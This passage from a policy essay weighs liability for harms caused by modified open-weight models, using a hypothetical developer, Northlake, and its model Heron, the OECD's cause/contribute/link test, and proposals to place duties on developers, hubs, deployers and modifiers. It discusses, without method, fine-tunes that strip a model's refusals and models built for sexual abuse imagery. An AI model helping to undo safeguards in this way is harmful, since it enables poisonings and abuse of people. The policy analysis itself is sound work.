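Northlake could also point to *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court refused to hold gun makers liable for how they marketed handguns that criminals later used. The court thought the connection between the makers, the criminals and the victims was too remote. No American court appears to have decided which of these cases an open-weight model resembles most. Because Hobart's knowledge mattered, a developer's lawyers might advise it not to search for derivatives, but a court can also ask what the developer should have known.

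### Cause, contribute or linked

The OECD's general due diligence guidance, a voluntary standard from 2018, has the most direct test of a company's involvement in harm caused by someone else. It separates three kinds of involvement, and each calls for a different response.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Its own activities are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to remedy it |
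| Contributes | Its activities combine with another party's, or substantially help or encourage that party to do harm | Stop its own contribution, use its leverage over the rest, and help to remedy the harm |
| Is directly linked | A business relationship connects its products or services to a harm that it neither caused nor contributed to | Use its leverage; it may help with a remedy but doesn't have to |

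The OECD distinguishes contributing to a harm from being linked to it by considering how far the company encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have foreseen it, and whether anything it did reduced the risk. A minor contribution doesn't count, nor does merely creating the general conditions in which harm is possible.

Suppose a stranger fine-tunes Heron to stop refusing, and a criminal uses the result to plan a poisoning. The criminal causes the harm, and the stranger very probably contributes to it. Northlake doesn't cause it, because the original Heron would have refused.

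If Northlake had filtered the relevant knowledge out of Heron and tested modified versions before release, its best argument would be that it created only general conditions for the harm. It might not even be directly linked to the harm, because an anonymous download may not amount to a business relationship. If its own tests had shown that an hour of fine-tuning produced usable instructions, and it released Heron anyway, the argument for contribution would be strong. Northlake couldn't fully stop contributing, because people would keep their copies, but it could stop distributing Heron, warn users, change the next model and help to compensate the victims.

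A company's position can change. A hub that unknowingly hosts the no-refusal model may be only linked to the harm. If someone sends the hub good evidence that people are using the model for poisonings and the hub leaves the file up, it is closer to contributing.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for a tougher text, criticises the OECD's new AI guidance for not listing the many human rights, labour and environmental harms of AI or giving detailed examples. The criticism is fair for derivatives, because a worked example of a harmful fine-tune would have shown where the OECD thinks contribution to harm begins. OECD Watch also complains that the guidance doesn't mention that governments use AI and may misuse it, or explain how other laws and standards fall short on remedy and on consulting affected people.

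It does welcome the six steps and the emphasis on involving affected people at every step. People affected by derivatives, such as the women shown in sexual deepfakes, often have no connection to the developer. The OECD plans to publish example cases online, and OECD Watch wants them to cover the most serious risks and the main types of company.

### Three views of who should answer

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) that people should answer for the decisions they control. He would hold developers responsible for testing and release, hubs for recording where files came from and checking that they are intact, product builders for what a system can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. The Drupal project, for example, is responsible for how it handles a security flaw in its code, but not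 for a fraudulent website that someone runs on that code.

The strongest argument for this view is that it places each duty on someone who can carry it out. A database command from a coding agent does damage only if the agent has permission to run it, and the company that sets the permissions can withhold it. Northlake can't see those settings. Buytaert also compares AI with drink-driving, where the law separately regulates car makers, drivers and bars. And if only a few large companies could afford to meet the rules for releasing a model, everyone else would have to depend on those companies.

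Buytaert accepts that release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. He would let governments block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This standard leaves most of the disagreement about ordinary releases unresolved. Northlake fully controls what it puts into Heron, so under the principle it has a duty to test, but the principle doesn't settle how many of the later changes made by strangers the tests should cover.

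Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modifications. The original developer's safeguards affect every derivative, while modifiers are numerous and scattered across the world. Rules on the original model achieve little if anyone can cheaply undo its safeguards. Data filtering has worked against cheap tampering, which supports part of this argument, since a modifier can't filter the training data after the model has been trained.

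They also warn that a developer that fears punishment for changes it can't predict may restrict harmless ones too, and that a regulator with power only over the developer couldn't act against a modifier when the safeguards fail. They therefore recommend voluntary guidance for developers and modifiers now, and targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties could include testing the changed model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.

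A third view puts most of the duties on hubs and on the companies that deploy models. They can act after release, when the harm is real, as Civitai did under pressure from payment companies. Deployers also know what the model is being used for, and Hacker and Holweg point out that a model writing a birthday poem needs much less scrutiny than the same model giving mental health advice.

Some laws already take this approach. The EU's Digital Services Act makes hosting services accept reports of illegal content and act on them. From January 2027, California will bar sites that host model weights from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't label their output as the state's AI Transparency Act requires. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images published without consent, but it doesn't cover the models used to make them.

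### A merge, a clinic and a model built for abuse

The hobbyist who merged the clinical model with the no-refusal model had complete control over the merge but probably little idea of what the resulting model could do. Making that person answer for every later use would be harsh, and pointless if nobody could identify them. Northlake knew more about Heron's dangerous abilities and could have predicted that someone would make a merge like this, though not this exact one. It makes sense for Northlake to deal with the most dangerous knowledge before release and for the hobbyist to name the parent models, and the hub could check that the names are there.

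The principle that responsibility should follow control works best for the clinical firm. The firm chose the training data, promised clinics a working product and earns money from it, so it should test the product and pay if a patient is injured because of a bad note. Northlake couldn't test how the model handles Portuguese medical abbreviations in a particular clinic. But the firm needs to know how Northlake trained Heron and where the model tends to fail. That need is a good reason to narrow the EU's open-source exemption, so that a company the size of Northlake would have to publish this information even when its model is free.

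A model built to make sexual images of a particular woman is morally the easiest case, because its maker and users are to blame. But they are often anonymous, so blaming them achieves little. Williams and colleagues note that in 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to deal in AI models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Criminal investigators have powers that Northlake doesn't. The original developer can make abuse harder by leaving sexual images out of the training data, but people who have such images can train the model on them later. For someone trying to stop the abuse quickly, the hub's duty to remove the file is the most useful, even though copies will probably survive elsewhere.

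No single party is the right one to hold responsible in all three cases. The argument for putting some duty on the original developer is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic and the dangerous ability came from the developer's own training. It is weakest when the modifier supplied the harmful data or chose the risky use.

### What each duty would cost a small modifier

Fine-tuning Heron on 100 million tokens would take about 3.3 processor-hours, or $10 at the price and speed assumed earlier. Reaching the Commission's one-third line would cost about $500,000. Even if it measures danger poorly, the line therefore exempts almost every hobbyist and small firm from a provider's duties.

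Even a small fixed cost matters when a fine-tune costs $10, since a $500 lawyer's letter would cost 50 times as much. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for these companies while keeping them liable for harm. Liability could still be the larger burden for the clinical firm, which might need insurance before selling to a hospital.

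Naming the parent models and the licence is the easiest duty to meet, because software can usually fill in the fields. A short description of the training data might take an afternoon, but the clinical firm would have to write it without revealing anything about patients.

Checking whether the modified model still refuses a thousand harmful questions would cost less than a dollar in computing. Testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon is harder, because the modifier would need experts and test questions that developers often keep private. A rule requiring the weapons test for every fine-tune would end most hobbyist work, and the people who remove safeguards on purpose would ignore it.

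Duties that apply to each file would fall heavily on people who publish compressed copies. The repackager in the 10a Labs data who has more than 26,000 models would need about 4,300 hours to fill in a ten-minute form for each, which is more than two years of full-time work. But a program could copy each parent model's name, licence and warnings into all 26,000 pages overnight, if the parent's page had them.
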